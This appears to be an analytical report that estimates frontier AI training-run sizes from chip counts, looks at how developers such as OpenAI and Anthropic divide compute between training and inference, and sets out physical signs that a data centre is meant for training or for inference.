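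If a developer has solved these problems, the size of its whole fleet limits its largest run. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have done about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 35% of their 8-bit peak, but OpenAI would have had to switch off ChatGPT and stop every experiment for that time. In its projections for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the available supply of power and chips for a distributed run. OpenAI's entire fleet was about 11% of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 (if chips took one quarter to start work), so almost no company could have reached even the bottom of that range then.

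### What Meta did with 100,000 H100s

Meta has published enough to compare some of its runs with its hardware. It trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the size of the run follows from the model itself, without any knowledge of the chips:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

About 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 69 days for the run. Meta had built clusters of about 24,000 H100s. One such cluster could have done 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about twice what the run used.

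The difference was larger for the next generation. In 2024 Meta said it was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which has a 90-day ceiling of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta trained Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model it described, on 32,000 GPUs. At the speed Meta reported, those GPUs would do just under 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts Behemoth among the models that used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, or over 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Behemoth's run was therefore probably a fifth to a third of what the cluster could have carried.

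An analyst in late 2024 who assumed that Meta would use the cluster's full capacity for one training run would have overestimated the run's size by a factor of three to five, even with a correct chip count. Meta has not explained what the other GPUs were doing, but they need not have been idle, since it was training smaller Llama 4 models in the same period and must have been running experiments.

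Behemoth also makes it unclear what counts as part of a training run, because Meta used it to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. Epoch AI asks whether the computation for a large model should count towards a smaller one that learns from its output. If it should count, the smaller models' runs were much larger than they appear, and adding up all the runs would count Behemoth more than once.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

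OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Previously, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much computation to train each whole-numbered GPT model as the one before.

Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these methods, tripling post-training computation improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining computation. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it adds only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.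 In its illustration, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million.

This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI lacked the time and chips for the necessary experiments. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, each trial is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and good training tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

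Another constraint was that OpenAI needed its GPUs for other work. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. By the formula, 200,000 H100s would need nearly five months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, so a three-month run would require more of them. Josh You thought that such a run would occupy around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's computing goes to inference. A run on 200,000 GPUs would take another 40%, leaving 16% for all the company's experiments.

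OpenAI has not published the size of either run, so all of this is inference from outside. Still, the explanation fits the rest of the evidence well. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run appears to have shrunk.

### Did GPT-6 reverse it?

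In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep growing at its recent pace without adding substantially to the total computation. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight, and tripling it would then double the total. Epoch AI said the forecast could be wrong, for example if good data or training tasks for reinforcement learning were in short supply.

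The forecast was right. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. "Largest-ever" includes GPT-4.5, so the comparison doesn't depend on an outside estimate. OpenAI credits "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The forecast was fairly safe given how fast OpenAI's fleet was growing, but the same growth had not produced a larger run the year before.

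The best available estimate of Astra's training compute is Epoch AI's figure of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that this was the highest for any model in Epoch AI's database.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", which the article takes to mean server racks. Huang clearly meant GPUs, because 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100e, more than all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025.

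One building at Abilene holds about 50,000 GB200s, so the run needed about two buildings. By Epoch AI's dates, the first two were in use by 24 December 2025 and the next two started on 23 May 2026. If OpenAI had waited for the second pair, it would have had less than 15 weeks to pretrain, post-train and test Astra before the launch. More likely, OpenAI gave the run nearly everything on the site during the winter and spring. At 35% of their 8-bit peak, 100,000 GB200s would reach 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 62 days. At 19%, they would take about 115 days. Either run would fit into the five months before the third building started.

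This supports the estimate only weakly, because Epoch AI probably began from the same GPU count. A run that lasted all five months at 35% utilization would have used 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the 100,000 GPUs were for pretraining, so reinforcement learning may have added a substantial amount of compute.

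| Run | Chips | 90-day ceiling (FLOP) | Estimated size (FLOP) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | about 85% |
| Llama 3 405B | 24,000 H100s | 7.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 50% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 100,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.6–1.0 × 10^26 | 20–30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100,000 GB200s | 1.4 × 10^27 | 9.4 × 10^26 | about 70% |

The ceilings are based on 40% utilisation at 16-bit precision for the A100s and H100s and 35% at 8-bit for the GB200s. OpenAI seems to come much closer to its ceilings than Meta does, but part of the difference comes from how outsiders learned the chip counts. The counts for GPT-4 and Astra include only the chips in the run, while those for the two Llama models include the whole cluster, even chips that did something else. Astra is the only one of the four with separate evidence, from the buildings at Abilene,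 that the run took up most of its site.

### The other large runs of 2026

Astra used much more computation than earlier models, but less than the old trend would predict. It took about 47 times as much as GPT-4, which was released three and a half years earlier, so computation grew about threefold a year. Our World in Data puts growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.3-fold a year. If the largest run had grown at that rate from GPT-4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. If computation had kept increasing a hundredfold per generation, GPT-6 would have taken 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is more than 200 times the estimate for Astra and far more than any existing cluster could carry out.

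The seven largest estimates in Epoch AI's database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's absence doesn't show that its runs are small, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Amazon's Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. In 90 days it could have done 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at 19% of its 8-bit peak, or 2.5 × 10^27 at 35%. Anthropic could therefore have trained a model larger than Astra at that site alone, but public information doesn't show whether it did.

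The same gap makes it hard to say how many very large runs there have been, because a count of published estimates would miss some of them. The first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and an extrapolation of past trends gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Smaller developers sometimes disclose more. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, which at 35% utilisation would be at most about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual total was probably well below that, because generating attempts one token at a time usually leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

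The largest training runs that clusters could carry have grown faster than the known runs. If all its buildings worked as one machine, Colossus 2 could carry about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with the 584,000 chips implied by Epoch AI's late-November estimate. That is more than eight times the estimate for Astra. Astra is also behind the pace of Epoch AI's projection, which reaches a run on 2.5 million H100e by late 2027. The projection implies about 380,000 H100e in September 2026, while Astra's 100,000 GB200s are equivalent to about 253,000.

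OpenAI could catch up quickly. Huang also wrote that 400,000 GPUs were due to come online for whatever follows Astra. At 50,000 per building, that is the capacity of all eight buildings at Abilene, so the number may describe the finished campus rather than a planned run. If OpenAI did use all 400,000 GPUs together, they would equal about a million H100e and could perform at most 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run of that size by April 2027 would be back on Epoch AI's path.

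## How developers divide compute among final runs, experiments and inference

Final training runs use a small part of the computing that a developer pays for. In the best-documented case, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The final runs of the models it released around then probably cost about $450 million, or 9% of the R&D total. An analyst who wants to estimate the size of a run from the number of chips a developer has therefore needs to know how the developer divides them, and few developers publish that.

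### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning that the cost was spread over several years' accounts, so the full amount was larger. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. Three years would make it $3 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research", so Epoch AI adds the two together.

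The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but the totals are plausible. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, so spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50%. OpenAI also made large losses, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion in total.

To separate final runs from other uses of compute, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025. The highest estimate was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024. The estimate of its cluster size comes from studies of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, based partly on satellite images. The cost is the number of chips multiplied by the hours of training and the price per chip-hour.

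| GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| All three multiplied | $130 million | $1.19 billion |

The bottom row makes the cost look more uncertain than it is. Each low figure is a 10th percentile, meaning that Epoch AI sees one chance in ten that the true value is lower. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are that low is one in a thousand, and the same goes for the high figures. Adding the squares of the logarithms, as for the errors in a site estimate, gives a better range:

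e^√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 3.7

So the top of an 80% range should be about 3.7 times the bottom, rather than 9 times. Centred on $390 million, the range is roughly $205 million to $750 million. It may be even narrower, because a larger cluster would probably have finished sooner. But if OpenAI trained the model mostly somewhere else, the chip count could be wrong by more than the range allows.

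OpenAI's other final runs in this period were much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that OpenAI's reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the compute of the models they were built on. If H100s run at 40% utilisation and cost $2 an hour each, the middle estimates for all the final runs except GPT-4.5 add up to about $55 million. Even if every high figure is used, including $3 an hour, all the final runs would cost about $1.7 billion, a third of the R&D total. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of that total.

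The rest, probably about $4.5 billion, includes experiments, failed runs, models that OpenAI never released and early work on models that came out after March 2025, although all of it is often described as "experiments".

### Other developers and later years

OpenAI divided its compute spending more evenly in 2025. It was on course to spend about $9 billion of a reported $16.3 billion on R&D, which leaves $7.3 billion for inference. Inference spending had grown about fourfold in a year, while R&D spending had nearly doubled.

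OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, roughly support the total. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Some of that sum, about $17 billion, may not have been for computing, and OpenAI also rented computing from other companies.

Epoch AI found enough data for similar breakdowns at only three other companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies' figures are the most reliable, because both published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI treats the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost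 of inference.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7.3 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

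The R&D share is highest at the companies with the least revenue. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in six months, and MiniMax had $53 million in nine months. A developer with few customers spends little on serving them but still has to pay for experiments to compete.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave investors a much better view of the company's total spending on computing. Its "compute and infrastructure" line covers both training and serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion.

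Anthropic also reports "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by this line. It rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, puts it at 1.72 for the third quarter. The division of compute between functions can't be worked out from this ratio alone, because the ratio would rise if Anthropic served customers more cheaply or if it cut back on training while sales grew.

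The filing helps to check the press reports about 2025. Sacra gives compute spending of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year and revenue of about $2.04 billion for the last three. At a ratio of revenue to compute spending of 0.69, the last quarter's compute would have cost about $2.96 billion, bringing the year's total to $7.3 billion. The press figures add up to $6.8 billion, about 7% less. This supports the total well, but the split between $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion still depends on The Information.

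Downing concluded from the filing that most of Anthropic's compute in 2026 goes to R&D. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cites a margin from the same filing that supports this conclusion. Compute cost 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, but an 85% margin leaves only 15% of revenue for costs, so it must exclude most of the compute. If it is the margin after serving customers, and applies to that half-year, inference cost at most $2.4 billion and R&D took at least $6.5 billion, or 73% of compute spending.

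That would be a surprisingly fast change, because Anthropic would have earned $6.70 for each dollar spent on inference, compared with about $1.70 in 2025. The margin may cover only some customers or leave out the cost of free users, in which case the R&D share is lower. An R&D share of 60% to 73% seems reasonable.

### What each accounting category hides

"R&D compute" includes a lot of inference, in the sense of running models to produce outputs. Models generate attempts during reinforcement learning, and researchers also run models to test them, produce training data and write code. A company may count all of this as R&D. The category can also include capacity that a developer has reserved but isn't using.

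Figures for inference usually count only the inference that the developer pays for, so OpenAI's figure presumably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. If 45% of OpenAI's own compute goes to inference and Microsoft's chips add the equivalent of another 25% of OpenAI's compute, the inference share rises to 70 ÷ 125 = 56%. If they add 50%, which Epoch AI gives as an upper limit, the share is 95 ÷ 150 = 63%. OpenAI's models therefore probably used more compute for serving customers than for R&D in 2025, although OpenAI itself spent more on R&D compute than on inference.

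The Chinese figures also leave out some inference. MiniMax and Z.ai let anyone download many of their models, and other companies that run those models pay for the inference themselves.

Spending is also a poor guide to how a developer divides its chips when their prices differ. Short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, but it cost $4.50 per H100e-hour, against $1.30 for the rest, so it would have provided only 23% of the computing. If Anthropic used all the short-term chips to serve customers, inference took at least about half of the spending, but not necessarily half of the chips.

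Annual totals also don't show when chips move from one use to another. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. A developer with such a system could train on a group of chips one month and use them to serve customers the next, without any visible change in its accounts.

### Why training and inference might cost about the same

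In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At the time, developers trained leading models on around 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so one training run used about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, which is close to a year of inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this similarity was not a coincidence.

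A developer can often get equally good answers by training a model more heavily or by using more compute on each answer, for example by generating several and choosing the best. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training lets it cut inference to a tenth, the total falls from 101 units to 20, with 10 for each. The same reasoning applies when training uses far more compute than inference, so a large imbalance in either direction is wasteful.

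The exchange rate need not be one to one. Suppose that multiplying training by 10^β lets the developer divide inference by 10^α. For a small change, raising training compute *T* by β% then saves α% of inference compute *I*. The cheapest division is the one at which the extra cost equals the saving:

β*T* = α*I*, so training's share of the total = α ÷ (α + β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, training should take two-thirds of the compute. A developer that divided 300 units equally could raise training from 150 to 189 and lower inference from 150 to 95, using about 16 fewer units with no loss of quality. If it started with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes would raise the total to 315.

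A survey by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) provides evidence for the exchange rate by listing how far each known technique can shift compute between training and inference. Training a smaller model on more data than usual can cut inference compute by up to 0.7 orders of magnitude in exchange for 1.2 more of training, which would put training's best share at 37%. Generating many answers, when checking them takes little compute, can replace 3 orders of magnitude of training compute with 6 of inference, which implies a share of 67%. These percentages are rough because the rule applies to the exchange rate at the developer's current position, not the average over the technique's whole range. But they suggest that giving training between one-third and two-thirds of the compute would be close to optimal.

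If all R&D counts as training, OpenAI's 55% and Anthropic's 60% in 2025 are within that range. OpenAI's 74% in 2024 is slightly above it, MiniMax's 79% is further above, and Z.ai's 95% is far above.

Some R&D probably shouldn't count, though. In the argument, *T* is the compute that goes into a model, and OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost only a quarter as much as inference. By that measure, OpenAI spent too little on training. Whether experiments belong in *T* depends on whether they grow with the final run. If a run twice as large needs twice as much preparation, the developer should compare its whole R&D budget with inference. If the experiments would cost the same anyway, only the final run counts. Experiments probably grow with the final run but less than proportionally, since many use small models but the last trials before a large run have to be large themselves. OpenAI's near-even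 division in 2025 therefore only weakly supports the theory.

Timing explains some of the departures from the rule. The rule compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it over its whole life, while accounts compare spending in the same year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's about threefold. At these rates, this year's R&D is mostly for models that will serve a much larger business. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D in 2024 was more than its $1.8 billion of inference that year, but less than its $7.3 billion of inference in 2025.

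The theory also assumes that developers know how much demand there will be. Z.ai may have been preparing for customers it did not yet have. Epoch AI thinks the theory is most likely to fail because developers run out of ways to trade training compute for inference compute. Inference could still dominate a developer's costs after it had used every known method of saving on inference.

### How much of a fleet a final run takes

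These divisions give a rough expectation for a single run. If a developer carries out one large final run a year and its fleet stays the same size, then:

share of fleet during the run = R&D share × final run's share of R&D × 365 ÷ days

The estimated $390 million cost of GPT-4.5's training run was about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If R&D was 74% of all compute spending and the run lasted 122 days, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the formula gives 17% as the run's share of OpenAI's fleet. Counting chips gives about 30%, since the middle estimate for the cluster is about 63,000 H100s and the fleet in the summer of 2024 was probably around 210,000 H100e. The two estimates differ because Epoch AI priced the run at about $2 per H100-hour, while OpenAI's total compute bill that year works out at about $3.60 per H100e-hour. At the higher price, the run would have cost $670 million, or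 13% of R&D compute spending.

The next table uses OpenAI's 2025 division, with R&D at 55%.

| Final run's share of R&D | 60 days | 90 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% of fleet | 22% | 13% |
| 20% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 67% | 40% |

Some of these combinations are impractical. If inference needs 45% of the fleet, a run that takes more than 55% would interrupt the service, and a run that takes 45% would leave only 10% of the chips for experiments. A developer that wants to spend a large part of its R&D budget on one final run therefore has to spread that run over many months.

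GPT-6 Astra used a smaller share of OpenAI's fleet than GPT-4.5 did. It used 100,000 GB200s, or about 253,000 H100e. If OpenAI trained it in the winter and spring of 2026 and the fleet kept growing fourfold a year, the fleet was then about 2.2 million H100e and the run used around 11% of it. Measured in H100e, OpenAI's largest run had grown about fourfold since GPT-4.5, while its fleet had grown more than tenfold. Reinforcement learning on other chips could raise Astra's share, but it would have to use more than 400,000 H100e to bring the share back to 30%. Astra probably used nearly all the chips running at the Abilene site, so a run can fill a campus and still use a small part of a developer's fleet.

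A leading developer's largest final run will probably use 10% to 30% of its fleet for two to five months. This range is based mainly on two runs at one company, though Epoch AI finds that other developers also use more compute for experiments than for final runs. If OpenAI has 5.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, as its planned spending implies, its next large run would use between 560,000 and 1.7 million of them. The 400,000 GPUs that Jensen Huang mentioned for Astra's successor are equivalent to about a million H100e, or 18% of that fleet.

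## Physical signs that a cluster was built for training or for inference

An observer trying to locate a final run that takes 10% to 30% of a developer's fleet would want to know which sites the developer built for training. Training and inference place different demands on a site's network, chips and power supply. Some of these differences are visible from outside, but the visible ones tend to be the weakest evidence of how the site is used.

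### Two kinds of building at Colossus 2

In October 2026, Elon Musk said SpaceX was configuring three buildings at Colossus 2 for training, with about 220,000 GB300s each, and a fourth for inference, with about 200,000. He said the inference building has simpler networking and less than half as much optical fibre. If he is right, an analyst who counted all 860,000 chips towards one pretraining run would overestimate its maximum size by about 30%.

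The fourth building is probably in Southaven, Mississippi. Baxtel's figure of 420,000 GPUs for SpaceX's two new campuses there equals the combined GPU count of one building of each kind. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk expected one campus, Gun Range, to be operational by the end of November and the other, Spam, in December.

Pretraining needs extra fibre between racks to combine the chips' results after every step. During inference, a chip exchanges data mostly with the chips that hold the rest of its copy of the model. Those chips often fit in one 72-GPU rack, so an inference cluster can have much less network capacity between racks.

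According to the Russian technology site iXBT.com, Musk said that SpaceX adds chips in multiples of 110,000 because of a limit on how many fibres it can physically connect to a central switch. The training building's 220,000 GPUs fit that pattern but the inference building's 200,000 don't, as one might expect if inference doesn't need the same kind of switch. Musk's figures are rounded, so this is a small clue, but it is useful because outsiders learn how many chips a building has far more often than how they are wired.

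A building with half the fibre could still train large models. Suppose each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model occupies 128 GPUs, so that each GPU holds about 3.2 billion parameters. In each step, a GPU has to send about 8 bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabits, to combine its changes with those of the other copies. This takes half a second at 400 gigabits per second and a full second at 200. If the computation in each step takes 6 seconds, halving the bandwidth makes the run about 8% slower.

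The loss would be greater for models that use only part of their parameters for each token, because their chips exchange much more data within a step. It would also be greater if SpaceX had left out some links altogether. So the fourth building is probably a poor place for a frontier pretraining run, but it could handle smaller ones.

Satellites can't photograph the network inside a building, so outsiders learn about it from orders for switches and optical parts, from people who worked on it, or from the owner. They may see trenches for fibre between buildings during construction, but a trench looks much the same however many fibres it contains.

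### Chips sold for one purpose

SpaceX chose the same GPU for all four buildings, so the order for GB300s would not have helped anyone tell the buildings apart. In April 2026 Google announced two more specialised versions of its eighth-generation TPU: the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google anticipated the growth in demand for inference several years ago. The table uses specifications from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

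| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (operations per second) | 12.6 × 10^15 | 10.1 × 10^15 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak operations per byte read from main memory | 1,930 | 1,170 |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The 8i has more and faster memory because a chip generating text can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. For each new token, it has to read the parameters it holds and its stored record of the conversation so far, and it does little arithmetic on each number. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it does far more arithmetic for every byte it reads.

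Google doubled the 8i's network bandwidth within its pod, the group of chips that its fastest links connect, to 19.2 terabits per second. The 8t and 8i pods differ more in shape and size than in bandwidth. The 8t's chips form a three-dimensional grid with its opposite edges joined, which suits training because each chip communicates mostly with its neighbours. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message takes up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's layout reduces this maximum to 7, which helps when any chip may need a quick reply from any other. For larger jobs, a second network can join more than 134,000 8t chips, with about 350 gigabits per second for each.

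A developer that used the wrong version would not lose very much performance. The 8i's peak speed is 80% of the 8t's, and the 8t reads memory at 76% of the 8i's speed. The 8i's smaller pods would also hinder a very large training run, and the 8t's longer routes would slow its replies to customers. But a company short of chips would often accept these losses, and Vahdat confirms that both versions can run various workloads.

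Google also gave the 8t a direct path from storage so that the chips don't have to wait for training data. Gupta and Mugazambi describe storage access as ten times as fast as on the previous generation. Whether a training site needs this depends on the data. At about 4 bytes each, the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection used to pretrain Beam would take up roughly 100 terabytes. Google designed its system for collections of a hundred petabytes, a thousand times as much, which presumably consist mostly of images and video. Storage servers are indoors and look much like other servers, so an outsider would normally need a purchase record to know about them.

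### Who has bought them

Companies have committed large sums to TPUs, but it is hard to tell how much is for training and how much is for inference. Parekh reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are for TPUs, that OpenAI plans to buy some, and that Oracle will rent them out. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

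That works out at 2.5 H100e per chip. Google's previous chip, Ironwood, is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, based on the specifications in Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, and Google sells it for both training and inference. If the new chips are half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 4-bit, an 8i is equivalent to about 2.6 H100s and an 8t to about 3.2. The shipments could therefore be nearly all Ironwoods or a mixture of generations. Nearly all Ironwoods is more likely, because Google Cloud still described the new chips as "coming soon" in November 2026.

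When these chips reach customers, orders for them will be more informative than orders for GB300s. A company that bought 100,000 8ts would be giving up memory that is useful for inference, which would be good evidence that it planned large-scale pretraining. An order for 8is would be harder to interpret. Google Cloud markets the 8i for "inference and reinforcement learning", so some buyers will want it for training.

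Google has since added the 8tx, which makes the division less clear. Google offers it mainly for secure inference, and also for small-scale training (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the 8tx replaces the Arm processors in the host computer with AMD ones. This change and the name suggest that the accelerator inside is the 8t, the training chip.

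A chip's name can mislead too. Amazon named Trainium after training, but Anthropic both trains and runs Claude on it.

### Size and location

Pretraining works best with all the chips close together, while inference can be spread over many small sites. Satellite photographs show how much a company has built in one place, which mainly helps rule out sites too small for the largest runs. The 100,000 GB200s that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra needed about 209 megawatts of IT power, so a 20-megawatt site could not have hosted that run alone.

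A large site could be for training or inference. Land, construction crews and power connections tend to cost less per chip when a company builds on a large scale, whatever the chips are used for. At Colossus 2, the inference building has only 9% fewer GPUs than each of the training buildings.

A site's distance from users is weak evidence of its purpose, because signals travel quickly, but the country it is in can be better evidence. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with rules about where data may go, so its agreement with Amazon includes more inference in Asia and Europe. A developer's new site in a country with strict data rules and expensive electricity is more likely to be for inference, while one in rural Mississippi could be for training or inference.

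### Backup power and batteries

An operator has more reason to buy generators for an inference site than for a training site, because customers notice at once when inference is interrupted. A training run can survive a power cut fairly well because the system saves a copy of the model at intervals and can resume from the latest one when the power returns.

Training runs can tolerate more downtime from power cuts than services with guaranteed availability can. In Mississippi, one of the states where power cuts are most frequent, customers have about 2.5 a year, according to Harress. If each one set a training run back four hours, the run would lose about 0.1% of its time. With the same ten hours of downtime, a service would fall below a guaranteed availability of 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours a year.

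Harress describes a permit application by AVAIO Digital, a data centre developer, for 50 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each in Rankin County, Mississippi. Together the generators could supply 150 megawatts, but they are only a weak sign of inference. A developer may install generators before it knows what its tenants will do, or because power cuts are frequent in the area. Conversely, a developer that serves customers from several sites may need fewer generators at each, because it can redirect requests during a power cut.

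Equipment that smooths power swings looks like a better sign of training, because a whole site's power draw jumps every few seconds mainly when its chips work in lockstep, as in training. Large batteries can smooth these swings, and they are visible from above. Epoch AI saw a battery facility connected to Colossus 2 in September 2025, about a month before it counted the first cluster as running. In November 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries there, possibly the largest such installation in the world.

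Smoothing uses very little of that energy. Even a 10-second swing of 1,000 megawatts, which would be extreme for this site, involves only 1,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 = 2.8 megawatt-hours. But the batteries also have to deliver energy quickly enough. Grid batteries typically take two to four hours to discharge, so a set that could supply 1,000 megawatts would hold 2 to 4 gigawatt-hours.

SpaceX is installing more than that, so it probably has other uses for the batteries. At the 1,680 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for October, 5.9 gigawatt-hours could run the whole site for three and a half hours. That would be valuable at a site that depends heavily on its own gas turbines, whether it does training or inference. The absence of batteries is also weak evidence, because operators can put smoothing equipment inside the racks. Measurements of the power swings would be much better evidence than the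 presence or absence of equipment.

### How much each sign is worth

The ratios in this table are rough judgements rather than measurements. A ratio above 1 favours large-scale training, and a ratio below 1 favours inference.

| Sign | How an outsider could learn of it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One fast network joins all the chips | Equipment orders, owner's statements | 4 |
| Much thinner network between racks | Equipment orders, owner's statements | 0.25 |
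| Mostly TPU 8ts | Purchase records | 4 |
| Mostly TPU 8is | Purchase records | 0.4 |
| General-purpose GPUs such as the GB300 | Purchase records, owner's statements | 1 |
| Unusually fast storage | Purchase records | 1.5 |
| More than 200 MW on one campus | Satellite images, permits | 1.5 |
| Less than 20 MW, with no nearby sites | Satellite images, permits | 0.1 |
| Remote location | Map | 1 |
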